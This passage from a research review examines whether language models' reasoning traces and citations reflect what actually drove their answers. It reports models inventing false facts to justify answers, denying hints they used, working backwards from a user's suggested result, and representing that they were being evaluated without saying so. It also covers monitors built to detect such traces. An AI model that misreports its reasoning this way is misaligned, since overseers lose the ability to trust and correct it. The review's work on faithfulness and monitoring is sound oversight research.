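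The researchers sampled ten responses per question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of that type had to lean towards "yes" or "no" by at least five points. The correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that lean. Suppose a model always answers "yes" when asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, but also answers "yes" six times out of ten when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube. Its accuracy is 100% on the first question and 40% on the second. If its answers to questions about river lengths lean towards "yes" by at least five points, the pair counts as unfaithful.

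In one real case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India was south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly from their hemispheres and answered no. Asked the reverse, it again answered no in one response, arguing that "south of" doesn't meaningfully apply to places on different continents. Across 200 responses to each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% to the second. In other cases, models changed the facts, for instance by giving a film a different release date when the question was reversed.

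Arcuschin and colleagues call this implicit post-hoc rationalisation. In the version of their paper published in 2026, they report the following rates over 4,834 pairs.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

The last figure represents just two pairs. The figure rose slightly when Claude could write up to 64,000 tokens, because Claude then invented reasons for a "yes" or a "no" on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

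R1's 0.37% and its 39% in Anthropic's test measure different things, so the two figures don't show that models are honest unless researchers interfere. Hint tests count only answers that the hint changed, while this study counts every pair, including the great majority in which the model may have had no bias strong enough to overcome what it knew. The study also can't detect a model that gives consistent answers for reasons it doesn't state. The low rates do show that recent reasoning models seldom contradict themselves in this systematic way.

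A contradiction also doesn't prove that the model chose its answer first and wrote the argument to fit. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the names might affect which facts a model recalls, and that these facts might then determine the answer. In response, they cite cases where a model kept its facts for one version of a question and altered them for the other, and probes that could partly predict the bias before the trace began. Neither rules out an effect on recall, since such an effect would also change the facts, and an answer that is predictable early can still depend on the trace. The change of argument about "south of" better fits the idea that the answer came first, because the model used the relevant geographical fact in one case and dismissed its relevance in the other.

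The researchers also found a failure that involves no bias towards "yes" or "no". On hard mathematics problems, models sometimes jumped to a correct answer using a step that they presented as sound in the trace but judged illogical when asked about it separately.

### Leaving out a hint and making up a reason

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that hint tests mistake incomplete traces for unfaithful ones. Its main experiments used three small models without reasoning training. When a hint swayed their answers, these models failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. For some of the models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

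The paper also samples up to 128 responses per question and uses the pass@k formula to estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ swayed responses mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B at $k = 16$ but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares. The paper interprets a chance that rises with more samples as a sign of incompleteness, and one that stays flat as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

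That interpretation is doubtful, because the curve rises for any model that mentions the hint in some responses but not others. If each response had a 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. The other 90% of responses would still not mention the hint, and a user normally sees only one response.

The paper's causal mediation analysis provides a better argument. It separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the trace from the part that reaches the answer directly, and it found that even traces that never mentioned the hint carried some of its effect. This finding also challenges an inference in the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, which treats the 2023 experiments as roughly holding the trace constant while the bias varied. If the bias changes which facts the model recalls or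 how it weighs them, the trace isn't constant, even if it never mentions the bias.

For a reader, though, a trace of this kind may be worse than an irrelevant one, because its arguments did help produce the answer but something the reader can't see selected them. Some traces also do more than leave out what swayed the answer. The claim that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders was false, much like the premises that models invented when Cox and colleagues steered them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models used a hint in a question but wrote that they saw none. Hint tests would be more informative if they counted silence, false support and denial separately.

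### Clues that take work to understand

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes the strongest case for continuing to read traces. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) points out that a model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without any reasoning, so there is little need for the hint to appear in the trace. But if a hint takes several steps to work out, the model has to write something about it.

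To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, a programmer's note gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR classed a clue as trivial if a model could work it out without a reasoning trace at least 99% of the time, and as requiring a trace if it could do so at most 1% of the time. The three hints copied from Anthropic's tests were trivial for every model. The questions were hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which a model can't easily guess. METR kept only problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten without a clue, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

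Under METR's relaxed standard, a trace was faithful if it either mentioned using the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Among 21,272 traces where the clue required written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly did neither. Under the stricter standard, which required a mention of the clue, the models were not reliable even with complex clues, because they often showed their working without disclosing that it came from the clue.

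A second model then saw the problem and the trace, but not the clue, and had to detect whether the first model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% even when the clue was trivial. The false alarms could still be a burden in practice. If 100 of 10,000 traces used a clue, such a detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others.

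These results come from 2025 models, and METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make them follow the clues. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. The prompt may also have made the models more likely to mention the clues, although the results held up under modest efforts to make models hide their reasoning.

The findings are more reassuring about elaborate plans than about searches for facts. A model can use a user's opinion about the Danube as easily as it could use Anthropic's hints. METR's detector could still catch the use of trivial clues because a model can't plausibly produce the answer to a very hard problem without deriving it. But on a factual question, a trace that recalls two river lengths and then answers looks the same whether or not the user's opinion determined the answer.

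### Training models to disclose influences

If a trace reports what an answer depended on, a reader should be able to predict how the answer would change under other conditions. Hase and Potts (2026) base a training method on this idea in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. A model answers a question that contains a cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the question, trace and answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence, trying up to ten times to get a correct prediction from the simulator. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

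A model could game this by blaming the cue every time, so Hase and Potts use a score that penalises false admissions as well as omissions:

$$G = \sqrt{\text{share of swayed answers detected} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}$$

A monitor that detects half of the swayed answers and wrongly flags 2% of the others scores 0.7, while one that flags every answer scores zero. Training raised the score by about 35 percentage points, more than explaining the test to the model or telling it to reason for longer did. The researchers tested models of up to 235 billion parameters. The larger ones gained more from training, although they were no more faithful before it.

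The method doesn't discourage models from following cues. A trained model may defer to a supposed professor as often as before, but its trace is more likely to show that it did. The improvement didn't extend to cues against an option rather than for one, which suggests that the models had learned to report only one kind of influence.

Hase and Potts also trained models on related questions with no planted cue, such as the same question with "most" changed to "least". Here the simulator had to infer from the trace how the model would answer a new question, which is closer to what a reader wants from an evidence search. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two percentage points.

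## When a model searches documents, does its answer rest on what it finds?

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine and read the results before it answers. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the format used by one such agent, Search-R1. The model reasons about what it needs to know and writes a query. The search engine adds its results to the text, and the model reasons about them, then either searches again or answers. To compare the lengths of the Danube and the Rhine, an agent might search for the Danube's length, read that it is 2,850 kilometres, and then search for the Rhine's.

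Outside documents allow a cleaner test than recalled facts do. Tutek and colleagues had to adjust a model's weights to remove a stored fact, and they couldn't be sure the erasure had worked. A researcher can simply delete, alter or move a document, then rerun the agent from that point with everything earlier unchanged. The log also records what the agent received, so the researcher can identify searches that it reports but never ran. But deleting a page about the Danube doesn't delete what the model remembers about the river.

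### Finding a document and using it

On hard questions, agents rarely succeed without the right documents. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares six agents on 830 questions. On 366 of these, some agents retrieved the key evidence and others did not. Those that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Agents evidently could rarely answer from memory alone, though memory may have helped them decide what to search for. Agents that answered correctly made 14 fewer searches on average than those that did not, so a long search does not indicate a well-supported answer.

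An agent may not use the documents it retrieves. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), more than half of agents' queries came from their own hypotheses rather than from leads in the documents, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. Agents also often failed to use evidence that supported the right answer. The study counts evidence as used if it appears in the agent's reasoning or answer within three rounds, so it could miss a document that influenced the agent without being mentioned.

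Agents that searched could do worse than agents that answered from memory when the supporting documents were blocked. This suggests that the searching agents sometimes gave up a correct answer because they couldn't find support for it. In those cases, the search affected the final answer as a check on one the model already had.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tests how two search agents respond to a hint naming a wrong answer. The hint raised the share of responses that gave that answer from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. In eight of the ten cases where Qwen3.5 gave the hinted answer, its searches had returned the page with the right answer, but it opened that page in only three. Nemotron's searches didn't return the page in any of its 21 cases. Readers can see from the logs where most of these searches went wrong, but not why Qwen3.5 kept the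 wrong answer in the three cases where it opened the right page.

### A correct citation and a faithful one

Many systems cite the documents they retrieve, and readers can check whether a cited page supports the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, argue that this check doesn't show whether the answer came from the page. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from.) Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a page that confirms it. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have drawn the answer from its training and then found a page that supported it. The citation is correct in both cases but faithful only in the first, and the paper calls the second post-rationalisation.

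They define a citation as faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The support requirement is questionable, because a model that misreads a page and cites it has reported its source accurately, even though the page doesn't support the claim. Other researchers drop the causal requirement. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), for example, calls a citation faithful if the source supports the claim, so a high "faithfulness" score may mean only that the citations are correct.

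Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to give answers with citations. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and ran the model again. The phrase on its own supports nothing, so if the model now cites this passage, it is probably matching words.

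When the added phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if it was a random one, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The paper's abstract describes this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalised. The experiment doesn't support that description, because it measured how often the model cited a passage after words were added to it, not how many ordinary citations were unfaithful.

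### Does training on correct answers improve citations?

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. They planted four consecutive words from the model's answer in another passage. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

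Their measure subtracts the citations that the passage would have received anyway:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers chose these passages because the model had cited them before planting, so the fact that it cited 79–90% of them somewhere in its answer after planting doesn't by itself show post-rationalisation. For passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by design, since removing the planted words restores the original prompt and the model then repeats its original answer. Khan and Bhuyan use the uncited passages for their main results.

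They compared an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three search agents that other researchers had made from it by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct final answers and, for R-Search, also steps of the search. The table gives the share of cited sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
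|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the original model's results on Wikipedia-based questions as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That rate fits two of the three sets, but the total across all three is 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight.

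Training brought no detectable improvement. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's rate on RAGTruth, which was three percentage points worse than the original model's. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, so a small benefit remains possible. The lack of a large benefit is unsurprising, because an agent that found the right answer but cited the wrong passage still received the full reward.

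The agents also weren't allowed to search. Khan and Bhuyan instead gave them five fixed passages, to keep the evidence the same for every model. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The results therefore don't show how the agents cite documents they find themselves.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that moving the citation to the altered passage could also be read as following instructions. The prompt told the models to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage did contain the words of the claim.

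The test also checks only the citation, not the source of the answer. The model may have learned from the article in both runs that Ledger played the Joker, and attached the wrong number in the second. A model could also answer from memory and cite the right article every time, so its citation would never change. One in seven is therefore good evidence that citations are easily misdirected, but a poor estimate of how many answers come from somewhere other than the cited page.

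Wallat and colleagues mention a more direct test, altering the relevant information in the cited document, but neither study ran it. If the citation is faithful, the alteration should change the answer or make the model fall back on other evidence or its memory.

### Documents that lead to the next search

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) tested whether an agent depends on the passages it reads. Their agent, also based on Qwen2.5-7B, answered 1,000 questions that usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles. It could search up to four times and read up to ten passages per search. For each passage the agent had read, the researchers deleted that passage alone and replayed the rest of the search.

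For one question, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It first found a passage identifying Linda Lingle as the governor. The passage didn't mention her party, so a reader couldn't answer the question from it alone. But the agent used her name in its next query to find the party. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such documents bridge evidence.

Their score for a passage combines three effects of deleting it: how much worse the answer gets, how much less relevant evidence the next query finds, and how many extra turns the agent needs. The researchers rescale each effect to run from 0 to 1 and add them. The first two effects can range from −1 to 1, and the third ranged from −2 to 3 turns, so a passage whose deletion changes nothing scores

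$$\frac{0-(-1)}{2}+\frac{0-(-1)}{2}+\frac{0-(-2)}{5}=1.4$$

A higher score means that the passage helped on balance. The researchers compared this score with a conventional measure of usefulness, which is whether the passage helps a model answer the question when the model sees nothing else. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.026). About 36% of the passages helped the agent but not the model that saw the passage alone.

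That figure is less informative than it looks because only 3.3% of passages helped the isolated reader at all, so almost any passage that helped the agent would count as bridge evidence. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point this out, and they also repeated the comparison using search engines' relevance scores in place of the reader. In that check, 27% of passages still had low relevance but helped the agent. The check left out more than half of the passages because the two relevance scores disagreed about them.

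A more serious concern is that deleting any passage may send an agent down a different path, which may lead to a better or worse answer by chance. On average, the agent's answers were slightly better after a deletion. Some of the apparent bridge documents probably helped only by chance, and the study doesn't control for this, for example by making a trivial change to the text and replaying the search.

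The researchers also tested whether bridge documents work by supplying names for the next query. Names that distinguished relevant passages from irrelevant ones appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages. This comparison seems to include names that were already in the question, which an agent would probably search for anyway. Names from bridge documents also appeared in the next query no more often than names from passages that helped neither the agent nor the reader (3.2% against 4.5%). The Lingle case shows how a document can redirect a search, but the statistics don't establish that most bridge documents work this way.

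The Lingle passage also supports the answer, because Lingle's party is the answer only if she was the sixth governor. A complete set of citations would therefore include both passages. Other bridge documents might supply only a search term. For example, an agent could find a name in an unrelated list, search for it and find all the evidence it needs elsewhere. The list would help explain how the agent reached the answer, but a reader wouldn't need it to check the answer.

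### Adding a false document

Researchers can also add a document and see whether the model's conclusion changes to match it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with two open-source systems that search the web and write long reports, each running on three models. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and generated documents that supported it. None of the reports endorsed the false conclusion without these documents, but 54.7% did when one was added. Adding up to four more raised the rate to at most 61%.

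This is much better evidence than a citation that the answer depended on the document, because the false conclusion appeared only when the document did. But it doesn't show that documents generally override what models know. Some of the false conclusions were about institutions, methods or results that don't exist, so the models had no stored facts about them.

The models could nevertheless have recognized that the documents were misleading. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models, including the three that ran the agents, had all identified as misleading when asked to check them using web search. Telling the agents to verify their evidence helped, but adoption rates in one of the systems were still 37–57%, compared with 60–76% without the instruction.

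Whether agents adopted a false document's conclusion depended heavily on when they encountered it, and also on its style, though neither makes a claim more likely to be true. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the document was there from the start, 44.2% when it arrived during research and 85.5% when it arrived just before they wrote the report. A late document leaves less opportunity for other evidence to displace it. The false document's position in the search results made almost no difference. Agents adopted the false conclusion 61% of the time when the document was written like a research paper and 37.5% of the time when it was written like a social media post.

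### A one-sided selection of sound sources

An agent can also reach a misleading conclusion from documents that are all genuine. Suppose six studies indicate that a treatment works and four indicate that it doesn't. An agent reads three of the supporting studies, searches for more like them and stops. Its report could cite all three correctly and still suggest that the evidence is unanimous.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measure this by giving every available document a score $Y_i$ from −1 (opposes the claim) to 1 (supports it). The average over all $N$ documents is

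$$\theta^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

In the example this is 0.2, while the average of the three studies that the agent read is 1.

In one experiment, a public agent, Open Deep Research, investigated 36 debatable claims, using a fixed collection of documents for each. In one version, the search tool favoured supporting documents, and in the other it favoured opposing ones. After the agent had read two documents, their average score differed by 0.58 between the versions. The first query was always the same, but by the fourth search the queries differed in 64% of the pairs, so early documents influenced what the agent looked for later.

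The average of the two documents was also 0.57 away from the average of the whole collection. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because even two randomly chosen documents would represent a divided collection poorly. On medical review questions, where other models read four documents each, the gap was 0.17 and the effect of the order was 0.24.

Xiao and colleagues propose a correction. It starts with a predicted score $m_i$ for every document, then adjusts the average prediction $\bar m$ according to how wrong the predictions were for the documents that the agent read:

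$$\hat\theta = \bar m + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_t-m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}$$

Here $K$ is the maximum number of rounds and $T$ is the number completed. The term $p_t$ is the probability that the agent would select the document it read in round $t$, and $s_t$ is the probability that the search would reach that round. A document that the agent was unlikely to select counts for more because it stands in for others that the agent probably missed. The researchers use only part of this adjustment to limit random error.

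On the public agent, the corrected estimate was 0.23 away from the true average. The predictions alone, with no information from the search, came within 0.24, so the predictions account for most of the improvement. The method also needs a complete list of the available documents and the probability of choosing each one, neither of which exists for a search of the open web.

This kind of correction can't measure how much the agent's choices tilted the evidence, because it is designed to give the same result whatever the agent chose. To measure this, Xiao and colleagues ran 4,800 searches in which the documents were chosen either by the agent or at random, and the search ended either when the agent decided to stop or after ten rounds. The agent's selections tilted the evidence on a given question fairly consistently across repeated runs, scoring about 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.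 The effect of its decision to stop scored only 0.10, so it seems to vary mostly by chance.

The study measures which documents an agent read but not what it concluded from them. A careful agent could notice that it had found only supporting studies and say so in its report. If it didn't, a reader could confirm every citation and every step of the trace and still miss the problem, because the missing studies would not appear in either.

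### Rewarding steps that the evidence supports

Xu and colleagues measure whether the parts of an agent's trace agree with one another. A language model judges whether each query follows from the reasoning before it and whether the next piece of reasoning makes proper use of the search results. To test whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning, a program checks whether that reasoning contains the answer. The table gives results on HotpotQA, the question set also used in *Bridge Evidence*.

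| Agent | Correct answers | Query follows from reasoning | Reasoning uses results | Answer appears in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

DeSA was nearly as accurate as Search-R1, although its reasoning rarely made proper use of the search results. It may have answered from memory or used the documents without mentioning them. Another version of Search-R1 often went straight from reading results to writing its next query. If that query contained a name from the results, as in the Lingle case, the documents had influenced the search even though the reasoning didn't mention them.

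The researchers then trained Search-R1 with a small additional reward for reasoning that made proper use of the results. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the share of such reasoning rose from 61% to 70%, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the beginning of training, the share reached 77% but accuracy was only 43.3%. They think the model learned to prioritize this reward over finding answers.

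In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) reward individual reasoning steps. Their models answer from supplied documents rather than searching. A checker compares each step with the evidence that the question requires. Training then reinforces only the supported steps when the answer is correct and discourages only the unsupported ones when it is wrong. The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% in a 7-billion-parameter model, while ordinary reinforcement learning produced no meaningful increase.

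A document can support a step even if the answer doesn't depend on that step. A model that can already name Germany's capital from memory can quote the page about Berlin, and the checker will approve the step. But another part of the training does encourage the model to depend on documents. Some questions lack a necessary document, and the training penalizes the model if it answers from memory instead of responding "I don't know". After training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave wrong or unwarranted answers 7.3% of the time, compared with 14.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. This figure combines ordinary mistakes with answers to questions that lacked a document, so it doesn't show how much more the model relied on the documents.

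Other methods reward different parts of the search. *EG-GRPO* (2026) gives credit to the turn in which an agent first finds each necessary piece of evidence. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards correct citations that form a complete chain to the answer. Both encourage agents to gather support, but an agent could gather support for an answer it had already chosen. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) rewards reasoning that is sensitive to the evidence, which is closer to rewarding answers that depend on it. The paper reports that this made agents rely less on their prior knowledge.

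### From documents back to memory

The difference between support and dependence also applies to facts a model recalls, which can likewise help it reach an answer. When Gemini listed the first nine kings of Nepal, those names helped it reach the tenth, much as Lingle's name helped the agent find her party.

Selection bias probably affects memory too. A model that first recalls an argument for a claim may then recall others like it. The experiments on documents don't establish this, and Xiao and colleagues' method couldn't measure it, because nobody can list everything a model might have recalled or the probability of each item.

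These percentages don't carry over to a model that searches its memory. The gap between 73.8% and 2.2% comes from questions that agents could rarely answer from memory, whereas a model searching its memory may have the answer from the start. The planting tests measure where a model attaches a citation, and recalled facts have no citations. Agents trusted false documents because of their apparent source and style, so a model might treat its own false recollections quite differently.

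Many real searches combine documents and memory. If an agent already has the Danube comparison in memory and then opens a page that confirms it, deleting the page would not reveal whether the agent had used it as a check. To find out, researchers would have to reverse the figures on the page, as with recalled lengths. Whether the agent could correctly report if it had relied on the page or its memory is a separate question.

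## Can a model report the computation behind its answer?

A reasoning trace can produce an answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. To check, researchers need evidence about the computation that doesn't depend on the model's own account.

### Two calculations traced inside Claude

Circuit tracing provides some evidence about the computation behind a model's answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model. They built a substitute for parts of the model out of components called features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise, such as "a number ending in 5". For a given prompt, they mapped which features influenced which others in producing the answer. They then suppressed or strengthened features in the original model to see whether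 its output changed as they expected from the map.

When Claude added 36 and 59, two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the sum, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools of adding the 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens. This was partly right, since Claude had used the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit, but the map of its computation showed no carrying. Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to do it separately, by predicting the results of sums.

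Claude gave that explanation after answering, without having written a trace. In the other case, it wrote its reasoning before the answer. Claude had to find five times the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't calculate internally, and the user mentioned having got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. The map showed that it had chosen 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by five. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64 instead of the cosine, Claude also wrote 0.8 and then 4, but this time it had calculated the root.

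An editing test might not distinguish these two traces. If researchers changed the 0.8 to 0.6, Claude might answer 3 in both cases, because the final multiplication could use the written number either way. The cosine trace is still misleading about where the 0.8 came from.

These are a few selected cases from one older model, and the maps leave part of the computation unexplained. The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases show that a model can misdescribe its computation, but not how often it does.

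### Seven attempts to locate the effect of a hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism by which a common kind of hint changes a model's answer. They told a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. On 48 of 398 questions, the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the professor's option with it.

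The researchers ran the model with and without the hint, then copied activations from the run without it into the run with it. If the hint takes effect at a particular place in the model, copying the activations at that place should undo it. They measured the model's preference for the correct option over the hinted one, $m$, and calculated how much of that preference came back:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}$$

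If the hint lowers the preference from 4 to −2 and the copied activations raise it to 1, then $R$ is 0.5. Li and colleagues ran seven tests of this kind, comparing questions where the hint had changed the answer with questions where it hadn't. Recovery was higher on the first group in only one test, a search over layers and positions. That search had selected the most promising locations using the same questions, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers tested those locations on other questions.

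Li and colleagues stress that the failure to find a compact mechanism doesn't make the traces unfaithful. The professor's influence may be spread across many parts of the model, and a trace could still report it truthfully. If the hint lowers the preference only from 4 to 3.9, the measure counts a gain of 0.1 as complete recovery, so questions that the hint barely affected can score higher than questions on which it changed the answer.

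In a second case study, the same model checked computer code for security flaws. Li and colleagues found a direction in its activations associated with writing that a flaw exists, and removed the variation along that direction. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same with random directions. This is weak evidence of a link between the stated step and the verdict, partly because the researchers' program could read the verdict both before and after the change in only 36 of the 59 cases.

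In the same study, the researchers had the model reread its own analyses. Probes on its activations very reliably detected whether an analysis included a given reasoning step, but simple classifiers given only the text did about as well. A model that reads a sentence about a security flaw will represent that flaw internally, so a probe can detect the idea whether or not it played any part in the model's verdict.

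### Detecting unfaithful traces

That warning applies to VERITAS, a system that Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. It relies on the Jacobian lens, a method Anthropic introduced for translating activations in a model's middle layers into words. The lens estimates how a small change in the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would affect those in the final layer $L$, at the same position and later ones:

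$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Averaging over ordinary text gives one fixed translation for each layer, from the layer's activations to the words those activations make the model more likely to produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add enough noise to corrupt this average, and they offer an improved version that mostly discards those positions.

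VERITAS starts from pairs of traces on the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful. It finds the words that best separate the two at each layer and in each fifth of the trace. The words associated with faithful traces included "text", "provided" and "assess". A simple classifier then predicts whether a new trace is faithful from how strongly its activations match these words and how the match changes over the trace.

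The table shows average accuracy over five datasets. Faithful and unfaithful traces count equally, so guessing would score 50%. The columns are the two models the activations came from.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A small language model reads the trace | 57.5% | 50.2% |
| Probe on activations at the end of the trace | 63.7% | 64.4% |
| VERITAS | 74.9% | 73.7% |

These results don't show that VERITAS detects the computation behind an answer. The researchers fed finished traces, most of them written by other models, to Qwen3 or Llama and recorded that model's activations, so the system mostly detects how a second model represents a trace. The training labels have a similar limitation. In one dataset, a trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges a planted hint. In the other four, experts judged the traces, although nobody can reliably tell from reading a trace whether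 it matches the computation.

The comparison with a language model is also uneven, because VERITAS learned from labelled examples and the language model had only instructions. A fairer test would compare VERITAS with a classifier trained on the words of the same traces, which the main comparison doesn't include. VERITAS could still be useful for picking out suspicious traces, but it would be a mistake to treat its output as an explanation of what the original model did.

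### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic has also developed a way to describe activations in full sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, which uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to turn an activation into a description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

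A description has to preserve information about the activation to earn this reward, but it doesn't have to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that the descriptions became more informative during training. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being evaluated but didn't write this down. The researchers checked their case studies with other methods. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer, so a single description is poor evidence. As with a probe, even an accurate description shows only what information the model had, not whether the model used it.

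*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained why Anthropic was putting more effort into tools of this kind and less into a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Models are doing more of their thinking without writing it out, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A complete account had also proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving workable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

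### Similar arguments for opposite answers

Researchers without access to a model's activations can check whether its explanation changes when its answer does. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked models 200 factual questions and showed each model a document that gave a wrong answer. Half of the questions were about subjects with very popular Wikipedia pages and half were about obscure ones. The study tested eight models, counting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice because each was tested with reasoning on and off.

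The main comparison used two prompts for the obscure questions. In one, the conversation included the model's earlier answer, and the user then reported finding a source that contradicted it. The other told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The model reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and gave its final answer. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

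Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" from the two arguments, then used embeddings to measure their similarity. The average similarity was 0.784 when the arguments supported opposite answers and 0.817 when they supported the same answer, so arguments for opposite answers were 96% as similar as arguments for the same one. Arguments about unrelated questions scored 0.140.

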